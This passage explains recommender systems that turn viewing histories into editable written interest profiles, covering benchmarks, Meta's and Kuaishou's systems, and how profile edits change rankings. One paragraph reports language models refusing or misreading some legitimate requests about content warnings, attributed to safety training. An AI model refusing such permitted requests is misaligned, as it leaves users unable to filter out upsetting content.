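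*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a test that Meta released for this task, weighs events instead of just counting them. A like, share or save is explicit evidence, while a long view is implicit and less reliable. An interest passes with two explicit signals, three implicit ones, or one explicit and two implicit, unless too many skips or dislikes count against it. The model being tested has to cite the videos behind each interest, and another model removes off-topic citations.

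In a worked example, a user liked one basketball video, shared another and watched two more at length, so the interest "NBA Basketball Highlights" passes. The same user watched two cooking videos for at least 30 seconds and skipped two others, so "Italian Cooking Recipes" fails. It would have passed with one more long view.

An interest such as "entertainment" would pass this check for almost anyone. To penalise vague wording, a judge sees the phrase with 50 videos and has to pick out the ones, five at most, that are the real evidence for it. In one example, the judge found three of the four basketball videos.

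Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eleven models on histories assembled from the activity of real users with similar tastes. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precision, at 82.4%, but found only 43.9% of the interests that at least one model had verified. Every model had higher precision than recall, and the paper concludes that the main problem is incomplete coverage rather than invented interests.

The paper's own test on 593 real users makes that conclusion look too optimistic. DeepSeek-R1's precision fell to 57.3%, and the precision of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, fell from 78.1% to 31.6%. An interest that fails the check may still be genuine, particularly for someone with a short history, but the system has little basis for stating it. Recall was low partly because the researchers measured it against everything that any of the models had found. When they examined seven of the models,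 they found that 41% of the interests had been verified by only one of the seven.

The 593 users had also listed their own interests, and a ranking of eight models based on those lists correlated at 0.67 with the benchmark's ranking. This suggests that the benchmark's scores can separate better models from worse ones, but not that users would claim the interests it verifies as their own.

Models did better when given more of the history at once. When the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B 200 events at a time instead of 50, it proposed 49 interests instead of 109, and its precision rose from 74% to 89%.

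### Keeping a short profile up to date

People keep watching after the system has written a profile, so Meta merges new activity into the old profile instead of starting again. Merging was slightly more accurate in Meta's tests and needs an estimated 35% fewer chips. *RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which each profile has at most eight entries, each with a topic and a short description.

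The system reads up to 500 recent views in batches of 50. A view counts if it lasted more than seven seconds or reached the end of the video. For each batch, a language model reports only which listed interests recur and which new ones appear, citing the videos. Fixed rules then require at least two videos for a new interest, track how long and how recently each interest has been active, and remove weak entries when the list is full. When the model was tested keeping these records itself, recommendations were hardly worse, but the records were often wrong, which fits *GISTBench*'s finding that language models are poor at counting evidence.

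Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to write profiles that predict behaviour. It writes eight alternative updates for each batch, and a scoring model rates how well each resulting profile separates videos the person later watched from those they skipped. Training then favours the updates that beat the average of the eight:

advantage = (score − average score) / spread of the scores

Watching and skipping are unreliable evidence of taste, because people leave videos running and skip ones they like. The researchers had another language model look at a person's recent views and predict which of two videos the person watched. They discarded the events that did not match its predictions, about a third of the total. This removes accidents, but it probably also removes the first signs of a new interest, which don't resemble the person's earlier viewing.

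The final version ranked a watched video above a skipped one 76.0% of the time on the filtered events, up from 75.2% before training. On all events, it did so 58.9% of the time, up from 58.7%; guessing would give 50%. The profiles therefore predict behaviour that a language model has classed as sensible much better than they predict behaviour in general. In a seven-day live test, giving the profile to the retrieval model raised time spent in the app by 0.139%. The comparison group had no written profile, so the gain can't be attributed to the training.

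The filtering also changed the wording. For one user's videos of tarot readings about love, the model trained on unfiltered events produced "Relationship Tarot Readings", the one trained on filtered events produced "Romantic Relationship Predictions", and the full method produced "Relationship Conflict Resolution Stories". The wording moved from what the videos contain to why the person watches them, which Zhao and colleagues regard as deeper understanding. This shift also makes the entry harder to check. The person knows whether they watched tarot readings, but the motive is a guess, and the researchers didn't ask users whether it was right.

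### Watched but not wanted

Grounding can confirm that a person watched something, but not that they want more of it. Meta asked its reviewers why they had rejected entries. In 41% of cases they had viewed the content without being interested in it, in 29% the interest had passed, and in 21% they said they had no such interest. Of all the entries on the list, about one in 20 described something the person had watched without being interested in it.

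Collecting more viewing data won't remove these entries. Someone who stops at every video of a public argument will soon have enough long views to pass any threshold, and Kuaishou's filter would keep those views because they form a consistent pattern. A ranker that learns only from viewing will keep recommending such videos, but a person who can see the entry can at least object to it.

Histories also leave out things people want but don't get. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to each rate written taste profiles, 12 based on their own listening and five on other people's. One participant said the profiles lacked carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. The recommender hadn't supplied this music, so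 the taste didn't show in their history. The same participant complained that about a fifth of the profiles featured a genre they didn't care about, because of a single track or artist they had played a lot.

People rated their own profiles higher than those of strangers. Listeners with narrow tastes gave higher ratings than those with broad ones, probably because each profile drew on only 15 tracks. Profiles with more rap scored lower, even after the researchers allowed for each person's usual listening. The differences by breadth of taste and by genre are tentative because the study had only 64 volunteers, all from one company.

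The ratings were also only weakly related to how well the same profiles worked for recommending music. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user and another for the recommender. That could improve both, but a user's edits would not affect the recommendations unless they also changed the recommender's profile.

### Sensitive interests

Some accurate inferences shouldn't appear on a screen that other people might see. Google runs each new persona through a safety classifier and keeps the previous one if the classifier finds something sensitive. Meta applies its sensitivity labels to both inferred interests and those users type in, and shows an error message if it rejects a typed interest.

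Sensitivity is a matter of degree. A teaching tool in *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions* (2026) scores inferred interests from 1 to 10 by how much they would reveal about someone's personal life, such as a health condition. It also draws inferences from combined sets of data, which a check on single phrases cannot account for. "Low-sugar recipes" and "foot care" look harmless separately, but a profile that lists both may suggest diabetes. Descriptions of motives can also be sensitive. Kuaishou's entry about resolving conflicts also mentioned healing and self-worth, which reveals more about the viewer than "tarot" does.

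A ranker may still use what the list omits. In Google's experiment, the existing recommender kept running and the personas only added candidates, so the videos behind a withheld interest could still influence the feed through the user's embedding. Meta displays only some of the interests that its recommender uses, and the ranking models also have other learned signals. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) presents a formal model in which sensitive attributes that a system has inferred can affect its output whether or not the designer intended it.

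Recommendations can also reveal such attributes to others. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) tried to infer the gender, age and occupation of MovieLens users from the films a system recommended to them and from data that some users had released. It concludes that recommendation lists risk exposing these attributes.

Hiding a sensitive interest protects the user from onlookers, but the user then can't correct a wrong guess that may still affect their feed. A platform could measure that effect by withholding the relevant viewing history from the ranker for a random group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's.

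## Recommenders that rank from an editable profile

A recommender can also turn a person's history into a readable interest profile and compute scores from it, sometimes adding information the person can't see. Editing the profile directly changes the input to the ranking, so the person doesn't have to like or skip dozens of videos before the ranking changes.

### Sentences with weights behind them

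An early version of this idea came from Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*. Their film recommender describes a person in sentences, such as one stating that they dislike adventure films unless the films are also thrillers. Behind each sentence is a weight, which the system calculates from the person's ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

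weight of a tag = average rating of the films with that tag

weight of a pair = average rating of the films with both tags − weight of the first tag

Suppose someone has rated five science-fiction films −1, −0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and only the last two are about space exploration. The average for science fiction is −0.3, and the average for the two space films is 0.45. The pair "science fiction" and "space exploration" therefore gets a weight of 0.45 − (−0.3) = 0.75, and the profile says that the person doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration. The researchers didn't go beyond pairs because people find it natural to say what sort of science fiction they like, but not what sort of science fiction about space exploration.

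The recommender ranks films using these weights and the films' tags, so the sentences describe the actual calculation. Balog and colleagues contrast this with a justification, which gives a plausible reason for a recommendation but may be unrelated to how the system chose it. A user can correct the profile by removing a weight or replacing it with a value such as 1 or −1. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of traditional collaborative filtering on fixed data.

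A sentence can still be wrong about the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user is said to like films tagged "australia", such as *Crocodile Dundee II*. The ratings may support this even if the user likes the comedy and doesn't care about the setting. The method also needs films that already have tags, and it ignores everything about them except the tags.

### From tags to free text

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed describing users in ordinary prose instead of tags. A language model would summarise a person's history in a few sentences, and the recommender would rank items using only that summary. They call the summary scrutable if it is short and clear enough for the person to review and edit directly.

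One example of an editable profile involves an invented film viewer. From nine ratings, the system concludes that the viewer likes science fiction and films about prison, and dislikes romantic comedies and complicated films. The viewer rewrites the summary to say that they do like the more refined romantic comedies and prefer positive science fiction to dystopias, especially at the end of the week. They add that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. A list of tags and weights would have no obvious place for the end-of-week preference or the fact that the viewer has already seen every Pixar film.

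A written profile could also state what someone would like to watch rather than what they have watched, and they could copy it to another service. But adding detail makes the profile longer, so it takes more effort to check. A recommender that works only from the text must also give two people with identical profiles the same ranking, even if their histories are very different.

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) tests the proposal with a system called UPR. UPR finds the features mentioned in a person's reviews of films or hotels, such as a hotel's pool, and favours those the person rates strongly, mentions often and judges consistently. A language model then summarises the person's reviews of the top five features in a profile of at most 200 tokens. A second language model, GPT-2, trained for this task, takes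 the profile and an item's name and predicts the person's rating. It never receives a user or item ID number that could act as a hidden profile.

On 288,693 Amazon reviews of films and television, UPR's typical error was 0.941 stars, compared with 0.925 for matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns embeddings from ratings. On TripAdvisor hotels, the errors were 0.804 and 0.786. These increases in error are small for such a short profile. However, in the ranking test, the models only had to order items that the person had already reviewed. Ranking Amazon titles by popularity alone scored an nDCG@10 of 0.896, compared with 0.940 for UPR and 0.941 for matrix factorisation. The test therefore shows little about how well UPR would find a good film in a full catalogue.

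To test edits, the researchers took 200 profiles that did not mention a chosen feature and had a language model add that the user liked it. UPR then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without it. The edits raised the share of top-ten items with the feature for every feature tested, without any retraining. People took part only in a separate test, in which five master's students judged the quality of 50 profiles from each dataset. They rated at least 92% of the profiles fluent but only 72 to 75% concise.

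UPR's training matters. *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (2024) used language models without such training and found that predicting from text profiles was about as accurate as having a language model predict directly from the history. But the profiles weren't always readable and were never brief, and the models could not use longer histories.

### A concept with documents behind it

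Another design keeps a list of named concepts but attaches more information to each one. It builds on the concept bottleneck, in which a model first converts its input into named concepts and then predicts from those. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) adapted this to scientific papers and TED talks in a system called LACE.

LACE starts with the papers someone has saved and a long list of possible concepts, about 116,000 of them in one dataset. It turns every sentence and every concept into an embedding, measures how far each concept is from the nearest sentence, and puts the closest concepts in the profile. It then divides the saved sentences among those concepts. The method for this, optimal transport, finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points, and here it assigns each sentence to only a few concepts. Each concept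 gets a "value", the weighted average of its sentences:

value = (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the embedding of the first sentence and q₁ is how much of that sentence belongs to the concept. To score a new paper, LACE compares the paper's sentences with the nearest fifth of the values in the profile, because a paper usually matches only some of a reader's interests. Papers at a smaller distance rank higher.

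The user sees the concept names but not the values, which are lists of numbers. Selecting "sentiment analysis" makes LACE rank from that concept's value alone, and deselecting it leaves that value out. Renaming a concept makes LACE divide up the sentences again and recalculate the values.

The table gives nDCG@20, in percent, for items that other users had already saved during training. ALS is a form of matrix factorisation.

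| | CiteULike-A papers | CiteULike-T papers | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 16.8 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| LACE alone | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| LACE reordering the top 100 from ALS | 24.9 | 19.7 | 12.5 |

LACE alone scored little more than half as well as the opaque method, but the combination beat both. The combination limits what an edit can do, because ALS chooses the 100 candidates without using the profile. A user who selects "sentiment analysis" can only move up papers on the subject that are already among those 100. LACE did better with papers that nobody had saved yet, which ALS can't recommend. On the first set of papers, it scored 29.4, compared with 26.3 for a method that looks for papers similar to the ones the person saved.

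Mysore and colleagues first simulated edits for 280 user-concept pairs. Selecting a concept raised a score for its presence in the top 20 from 36.7 to 49.8, and deselecting it lowered the score to 25.9. Many papers on a deselected concept therefore stayed in the list, probably because they also matched the user's other concepts.

Twenty computer-science researchers used LACE to tune recommendations from a collection of 100,000 papers, and the LACE paper reports that they significantly improved their lists. These participants were unusually well suited to the task, since most had written papers and knew the technical names of their interests. For the three systems after LACE, a language model or a script made the edits instead of people.

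### Mixing text with behaviour

A 200-word summary can't hold everything in a long history, so a recommender that ranks only from text tends to lose accuracy. One remedy is to add a hidden embedding of the person's behaviour. Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, did this with an adjustable weight, α:

user = α × text embedding + (1 − α) × behaviour embedding

A language model writes a summary for each user from up to 50 ratings, with the films' titles and genres. A second network turns the summary into an embedding, and an ordinary recommender does the same with the ratings. During training, a penalty pulls the two embeddings together so that one decoder can score items from either or from a mixture. The weight α sets the mixture, from only the ratings at α = 0 to only the summary at α = 1.

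In the toy example from the start, the cooking video is at (0.8, 0.1) and the prank video is at (0.2, 0.9). Suppose a person has watched a lot of pranks, so their behaviour gives the vector (0.4, 0.9). They then rewrite their summary to ask only for cooking, and the new text embedding is (0.9, 0).

| α | Blended user | Cooking video | Prank video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.89 |
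| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.72) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | (0.65, 0.45) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0) | 0.72 | 0.18 |

At α = 0.2, the person has asked for cooking and the prank video still comes first. With dot products, the effect of an edit is exactly proportional to α:

change in score = α × (new text embedding − old text embedding) · item embedding

TEARS uses a neural decoder, so its scores don't follow this formula exactly. But its recommendations also shifted more as α increased when GPT-4 rewrote summaries to swap people's most and least favourite genres.

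Penaloza and colleagues tested TEARS on films from MovieLens and Netflix and on books from Goodbooks. The table shows nDCG@20 for RecVAE, the strongest of the three recommenders they combined with text, and for the version of TEARS built on it.

| | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecVAE, behaviour only | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| TEARS, text only (α = 1) | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
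| TEARS, best mixture | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |

Ranking from text alone lowered the score by 6% on Netflix and 9% on Goodbooks. The best mixture was slightly more accurate than behaviour alone on all three datasets, so giving users some control didn't have to reduce accuracy. But the α that gives the best accuracy is lower than the one that gives the most control, so if a service tunes α for accuracy, users' edits may do less than they expect.

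The gain in accuracy may also depend on how it was tested. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave RecVAE only the ratings used to write the summary, at most 50 per person. A service with thousands of events per user could give the behaviour model far more data. A later study, which used other datasets and fixed α at 0.5, found TEARS less accurate than the recommenders it was built on.

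On Netflix, genre percentages mixed with RecVAE scored 0.542, nearly matching the 0.544 for written summaries. Genre percentages are also easy to edit, but they can't express a liking for a particular kind of plot. To test requests like that, the researchers picked a film or book that TEARS had ranked between 100th and 500th for a person. GPT-4 described its plot or themes in five words, then replaced one sentence of the person's summary with a sentence about that plot or those themes. At α = 1, the item typically rose by tens of places. Because the words came from the item itself, the test simulates a user who can describe exactly what they are missing.

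The alignment between the two embeddings also affects control. Removing the extra penalty from training reduced the average shift towards the newly favoured genre from 0.74 to 0.41, even when the system ranked from text alone.

A platform can also add a profile to its existing rankers instead of replacing them. Guo and colleagues describe Meta's profile as working this way. Such a system has no single α, but the rankers still weigh an edit against all the other signals they use.

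### Profiles from pictures, sound and trailers

The systems above depend on text about the items, such as titles, reviews or abstracts. CCBR, the system in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), instead uses multimodal models to describe H&M clothes from photographs, films from their trailers, and songs from the audio. A language model then combines the descriptions of everything a person has bought, watched or played into a profile.

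Neither model receives titles, product numbers or artists' names, so the language model cannot, for example, recognise a famous film and add what it already knows about the film's audience. A text encoder turns the profile into an embedding. The researchers first train the encoder to predict the mixture of tags in the person's history, then align the embedding with an existing recommender, much as TEARS does. A copy of that recommender's decoder scores the items.

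Across seven existing recommenders, ranking from the profile lowered nDCG@100 by about 3 to 6% for films, 3 to 18% for clothes and 9 to 32% for songs. Öncel and colleagues call these results competitive, which is fair for films but overstated for songs, where the most accurate recommenders lost almost a third of their score. Prose may be worse at capturing what makes someone replay a song, or the audio model may have described the songs poorly. CCBR beat TEARS at α = 0.5 in every comparison the researchers ran.

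CCBR can also replace the text embedding with an average of hidden embeddings for the items in a person's history. The researchers suggest using this more accurate mode for people with a known history, and the text embedding for new users and edited profiles. A service that did so would switch modes when a user made their first edit, so the feed could change in ways unrelated to the words they changed.

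Language models made all the edits in the experiments, either adding one mention of a tag or removing every reference to it. For H&M clothes, two other language models judged that more than 98% of the edits left the rest of the profile intact. For films, removing a genre reliably reduced its share of the top 20, while adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others. Drama's share was hard to raise or lower, probably because half of the films in the catalogue carry that tag, many of them along with another genre.

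The recommendations also changed when the researchers added new films to a person's history instead of editing the profile's text. The recommender had not been trained on these films, so they could affect the ranking only through the profile.

Generating a profile takes about 10 to 13 seconds on a single high-end chip. Encoding it takes about 20 milliseconds, and scoring the catalogue takes less than one millisecond. When a user edits the text directly, the system only has to repeat the encoding and scoring, which is fast enough for the new ranking to seem immediate. Describing the trailers for all 11,355 films took about 15 hours of computing, but each film needs this only once.

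### Measuring how far an edit moves the ranking

These studies measure control differently, so their results are hard to compare. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) offers a common test for text profiles. The test ranks 100 films, 50 with a certain tag and 50 without it, before and after an edit to the profile. Each ranking is scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen film with the tag ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. AUC is 1 if all the tagged films come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 for a random order.

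For example, suppose a recommender ranks four films in the order tagged, untagged, tagged, untagged. The tagged film comes first in three of the four possible pairs of a tagged and an untagged film, so AUC is 0.75. If a request for less of the tag changes the order to untagged, tagged, untagged, tagged, AUC falls to 0.25, so the edit's effect is −0.5.

The researchers tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings from *Does the Dog Die?*, a website where people record potentially upsetting content in films. For each tag, they added a scripted request to the profiles of ten MovieLens users. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the films using the profile and the films' descriptions. No people made or judged the edits.

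Requests for more of something raised AUC by 0.048 on average, and requests for less lowered it by 0.027. With 50 films of each kind, these changes reversed about 119 and 67 of the 2,500 pairs. Most requests worked in the right direction (89 of 94 tags moved up on request, and 76 moved down), but few users would notice changes of this size.

Rewriting the whole profile had more effect than adding a sentence, probably because it removed statements that conflicted with the request, but it is more work for the user. Stronger wording also helped, especially in requests to see less of something.

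Content warnings were much harder to steer than genres. The last two rows below come from a test in which the researchers told the ranker whether each film had the tag.

| | Asking for more | Asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Genres, with the tag supplied | +0.166 | −0.150 |
| Content warnings, with the tag supplied | +0.121 | −0.172 |

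When the ranker was told which films had the warning, asking for less of it had ten times the effect. Without that information, the model could often interpret the request but not identify the films it applied to. A plot summary of a few lines seldom mentions that the dog dies, and asking to avoid such films changed AUC by −0.001, or about three pairs out of 2,500. A free-text profile therefore still needs good labels, which a service could supply with the methods described earlier.

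Language models also refused or badly misread some requests, most often those for more content involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental-health topics. Zhou and colleagues excluded 53 of 128 warnings because the models did this more than a quarter of the time. They attribute the refusals to safety training. An upset viewer who types one of these subjects into a profile to avoid it may run into the same problem.

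After an edit, the film the person watched next kept roughly its old rank among films of the same kind, so the edit left most of the person's other tastes unchanged.

### Asking for less

When users asked for less of something, one of the rankers in *SteerEval* ranked it higher. This ranker used a text embedding to rank films by how close their descriptions were to the profile. Adding that the user does not want mysteries moved mysteries up the list, because the profile now contained the word. Across all tags, requests for less raised AUC by 0.047, almost as much as requests for more had raised it with the other ranker.

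TEARS had the same trouble with short requests such as "Less action movies". The researchers got around it by subtracting the text embedding from the behaviour embedding:

user = (behaviour embedding − text embedding) / 2

This works only if the system first recognises that the request is negative, and the researchers suggest using a separate classifier to do that. If a longer profile mixes likes and dislikes, the system would also have to separate them.

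Part of the problem is the training data. Ramos and colleagues found negative edits difficult in UPR because the average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, which left few dislikes to learn from. Purchase and play records contain no dislikes. Öncel and colleagues used the low ratings in MovieLens to train a version of CCBR on profiles that state both likes and dislikes. When they changed a profile from liking horror to disliking it, horror films consistently fell in the ranking in this version, but not in the one trained only on likes.

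Deleting "horror" is easier for these systems, but it only removes the stated opinion, and the user may still get horror films because of their other tastes. The 2019 model can distinguish no opinion from dislike without any training, since removing the weight makes the tag neutral and setting it to −1 counts against every film that has it. A designer can keep that advantage in a profile written mostly in prose by storing dislikes in a separate list.

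### When a concept carries more than its name

Even when a recommender is forced to rank through named concepts, those concepts can carry information that their names don't describe, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a model has to describe each viewer with a number from 0 to 1 for "cooking". Two groups like cooking about equally, but one prefers fast, loud clips. If training rewards only accurate predictions, the model may give that group 0.84 and the other 0.80, and the ranker may learn to treat anything above 0.82 as a taste for loud clips. A viewer who lowers the number from 0.84 to 0.80, expecting slightly less cooking, then gets quieter videos.

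LACE stores far more information about each concept than a single number could hold. Two researchers may both see "information retrieval" in their profiles, but the values behind the name will differ if one has papers on legal documents and the other has papers on genes. When Mysore and colleagues ranked from the names alone, nDCG@20 on new papers fell from 29.4 to 12.7. They present the extra information as personalisation, and most readers would probably want it, but more than half of that score depends on information the profile doesn't show.

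Prose profiles can leak information too, because a text encoder may learn to associate certain phrasings with certain viewers. The risk grows when the model that writes the profile is rewarded in training for predicting behaviour, as at Kuaishou, where "tarot readings" turned into a statement about resolving conflicts.

The most direct fix is to allow each score only a few values, such as yes and no. Both 0.80 and 0.84 then become "yes", and the difference between the groups disappears. This also removes any real difference in how much people like cooking, and usually lowers accuracy. Designers can also train the concepts on human labels first and freeze them before training the ranker, so that correcting the ranker's errors can't add other information to them. CCBR's first stage, which teaches the encoder to predict tags, partly does this. But a detailed score can still contain other information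 even if nobody trained it to.

A third approach carries the unnamed information in a separate path, as TEARS does with the behaviour embedding. This puts less pressure on the ranker to encode that information inside a concept, and the designer can measure how much the separate path contributes. The drawback, as in the table of cooking and prank videos, is that the more the ranker relies on that path, the less effect an edit to the text can have. LACE derives every value from particular sentences, so a service using it could instead show users the sentences behind each concept.

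Designers can look for leakage by rewording a profile without changing its meaning. When Mysore and colleagues replaced concepts with near-synonyms, such as "document retrieval" for "passage retrieval", Recall@20 fell only from 42.2 to 42.1. The rewording barely affected accuracy, but comparing the lists themselves would be a stricter test, because two quite different lists can contain the same number of relevant papers.

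## How an edit changes a deployed feed

Most of the research systems above pass an edited profile straight to the model that scores items, but in a commercial feed an edit has to reach several stages. Meta's CLEAR therefore gives each interest on a person's list a fixed identity, and retrieval, ranking and the later counting of what the person saw all use it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a person who adds "painting" to the list and suppresses "reality TV".

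### Storing the two edits

The person makes both changes on a screen called Your Algorithm, which Instagram announced for its Reels tab in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). The system parses the typed text, converts it to a standard wording, and then applies the policy checks described earlier. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter says they got an error when they tried to add "ads" to the topics they wanted to see less of.

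The system stores accepted edits separately from the interests that a language model infers, and the edits take precedence. If a user suppresses "reality TV" and later lingers on a few reality shows, the language model may infer that interest again, but the stored edit still overrides it.

### Why a new order is not enough

Suppose a user has never watched a painting video on Instagram. According to Meta, Explore's retrieval stage supplies at most 1,500 candidates. If none of them shows painting, changing their order can't put a painting video in the feed.

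A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. If a share p of the videos that retrieval draws for this person are about painting, and the draws are independent, then

chance of no painting videos = (1 − p)^1500

If one in every 10,000 draws is a painting video, there is an 86% chance that the pool contains none. At one in every 1,000, the chance falls to 22%, but the pool holds only one or two painting videos on average, and these must still be among the 100 kept. Real retrieval favours videos similar to those in a person's history, which makes the problem worse for someone whose history contains no art.

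Even when retrieval finds requested items, they may still rank low. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a second Meta system, which lets people type, speak or tap their preferences. They checked whether the existing ranking models already favoured content that people had asked for. One model predicts how likely a person is to press "Show More" on a post. The 90th percentile of its predictions, the value that a tenth of posts exceed, was 0.289 for posts that matched the person's stated preferences and 0.212 for other posts. For "Show Less", the values were 0.208 and 0.199, also slightly higher for matching posts.

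Xu and colleagues call these differences negligible, which is too strong for "Show More", where matching posts scored over a third higher. A single percentile also can't show how much the two groups overlap. Still, with predictions this close, many requested posts would probably rank below posts that users hadn't requested.

*Shape Your Feed* therefore searches for matching posts when someone states a new interest, and adds some of them to the ordinary candidates. A language model then scores how well each candidate fits the stated preferences. The system drops those below a threshold and orders the rest:

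final score = α × fit with stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The researchers tested this for several months on adults in the United States and Canada, who could only tap buttons showing reasons that a language model had written for each post. Adding the buttons without changing the ranking did not significantly improve the feed. With the full system, dismissals fell by 1.70%, dislikes fell by 2.74%, and consumption of new interests rose by 0.16%.

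On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the language model found only 74.7% of the matches. Its accuracy was 95.8%, but the published percentages imply that only about 87 of the examples were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would have scored 91.5%.

### Four searches for one interest

CLEAR also adds candidates in four ways. A word search looks for "painting" and for variants of the phrase that a model adapts to the person's profile. An embedding search retrieves videos whose embeddings are close to the phrase's. A third search takes posts in the person's history that support the interest and finds other posts that the same people engage with. A generative model can also produce candidates for that person and interest.

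The history-based search requires a candidate to be both on topic and close to the person's past activity. For someone who watches museum tours, it might reject a popular face-painting clip because museum lovers ignore it, and a museum café vlog that museum lovers enjoy because it isn't about painting. If someone has no relevant history, this search has no posts to start from, so the word and embedding searches supply the first painting videos.

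The system prepares candidates for established interests in advance. It searches during the request when an interest is new or its stored candidates are out of date.

A small model then estimates whether each candidate matches the interest. The system discards candidates that fail this check before they join the ordinary pool. The same model also checks videos that the ordinary recommender found, so a painting video counts towards the interest however it was found.

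### Promotion without flooding

The new candidates still have to compete with videos chosen from years of viewing history, so CLEAR temporarily raises the scores of painting videos in both early and late ranking. Higher scores make a top position more likely but don't guarantee one, so CLEAR can also reserve a few top positions for recently added interests.

To keep one added word from taking over the feed, a component called Fireball counts the matching videos the person has recently seen and lets the count decay over time. Guo and colleagues don't publish the decay rate or the thresholds, but suppose the count halves each day, promotion weakens above 6, and new searches begin below 3. If the person sees eight painting videos on Monday, the count is 8 and promotion weakens. If they see no more, the count falls to 4 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday, when the system searches for new ones.

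An earlier version updated these counts once a day, so it could presumably keep promoting painting all evening. In a six-day randomised experiment, counting in real time and adjusting the limits lowered a measure of "flooding days" by 15.4%. The paper doesn't define flooding days or report how common they were.

The opposite problem is an interest that fades from the feed after its first week. The earlier system stopped searching for videos matching an interest once the interest reached a fixed age. Its replacement reserves some places for the newest interests and gives the rest to those the person has seen least recently. In a seven-day experiment, this raised the share of active interests with a matching video watched for at least three seconds by 8.34% relative to the old policy. Older interests must also pass a threshold for recent views. If that threshold counts views of videos matching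 the interest, the system could stop searching for an interest that someone keeps on their list but seldom watches.

All this happens without retraining the recommender. The person's responses to painting videos become part of their ordinary history, and the recommender may later learn to find suitable ones itself. The system can then cut back the dedicated searches and increase them again if painting videos become scarce.

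### How often the request is met

Over one week on Instagram, users who viewed more than ten videos after an edit received a matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6% of their newly added interests. An interest counts if the user received at least one video that the system's own topic model classified as matching.

Meta checks those decisions with the separate language-model judge described earlier, which it had tested against human labels. Twice a week, Meta runs the judge on about 8,000 pairs, each consisting of a video and an added interest, which represent about 10,500 views. In the latest run, the judge rated 87.2% of the views as on topic. The Engadget reporter got an off-topic video after adding "snowboarding". The first clip in Reels carried that label but showed freestyle skiing.

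Combining the two percentages gives a rough estimate that about 69% of added interests received a video that was actually on topic, assuming that every matched interest received exactly one video and that errors were equally common for all interests. The true share should be higher, because many interests probably received several videos. But the judge's figure gives more weight to interests with many views, so it could hide poor matching for rare ones.

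For 82.6% of eligible people with an added interest, at least 5% of recommended videos matched their added interests. These matches include videos that the ordinary recommender would have shown anyway, so the percentage does not measure how much the list changed the feed.

### Removing the parts one by one

Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to five groups to find out what the system itself contributed. The first group had the full system, and each later group used a version with one more part removed than the one before.

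| Part removed, in order | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Temporary ranking boosts | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Negative filtering and spacing rules | No measurable change |
| Dedicated searches for the interest | 13.7 points |

The losses add up to 33.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the list affects what people see, since the groups differed only in which parts were switched on.

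Roughly 46% of interests still received a match with everything switched off. This estimate comes from subtracting 33.5 from 79.6, and it is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match. The ordinary recommender already shows some videos on common topics, and people may add interests that it has partly learned. A person who adds "painting" and sees a painting video that evening therefore can't tell whether the edit caused it.

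The figure for each part depends on the order in which the parts are removed, because the parts work together. The made-up results below show why, with boosts and reserved positions grouped as "ranking help".

| Dedicated searches | Ranking help | Interests matched out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 73 |
| On | Off | 54 |
| Off | On | 45 |
| Off | Off | 40 |

Removing the ranking help first loses 19 matches, and then removing the searches loses another 14. In the opposite order, removing the searches loses 28 and removing the ranking help loses only 5. The total is 33 either way. Meta removed the searches last, after the ranking help, so 13.7 points may understate their value. Meta removed the boosts while the reserved positions were still working, so the boosts may also matter more than 8.7 points suggests.

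The results also depend on the measure. When Guo and colleagues counted only the first 16 qualifying videos after an edit, each of the three effective parts contributed 12 to 13 points. Meta designed, ran and reported all of these tests on its own system.

### Suppressing reality TV

A request for painting succeeds when one good video arrives, but a request for no reality TV fails when one gets through. Suppose the ordinary recommender would show ten reality-TV clips in a day, and a filter independently catches each with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one appears is

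1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The filter removes nine-tenths of reality TV, but some still appears on about two days in three. In contrast, if the system sends three videos for "painting" and each has an 87% chance of being on topic, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is.

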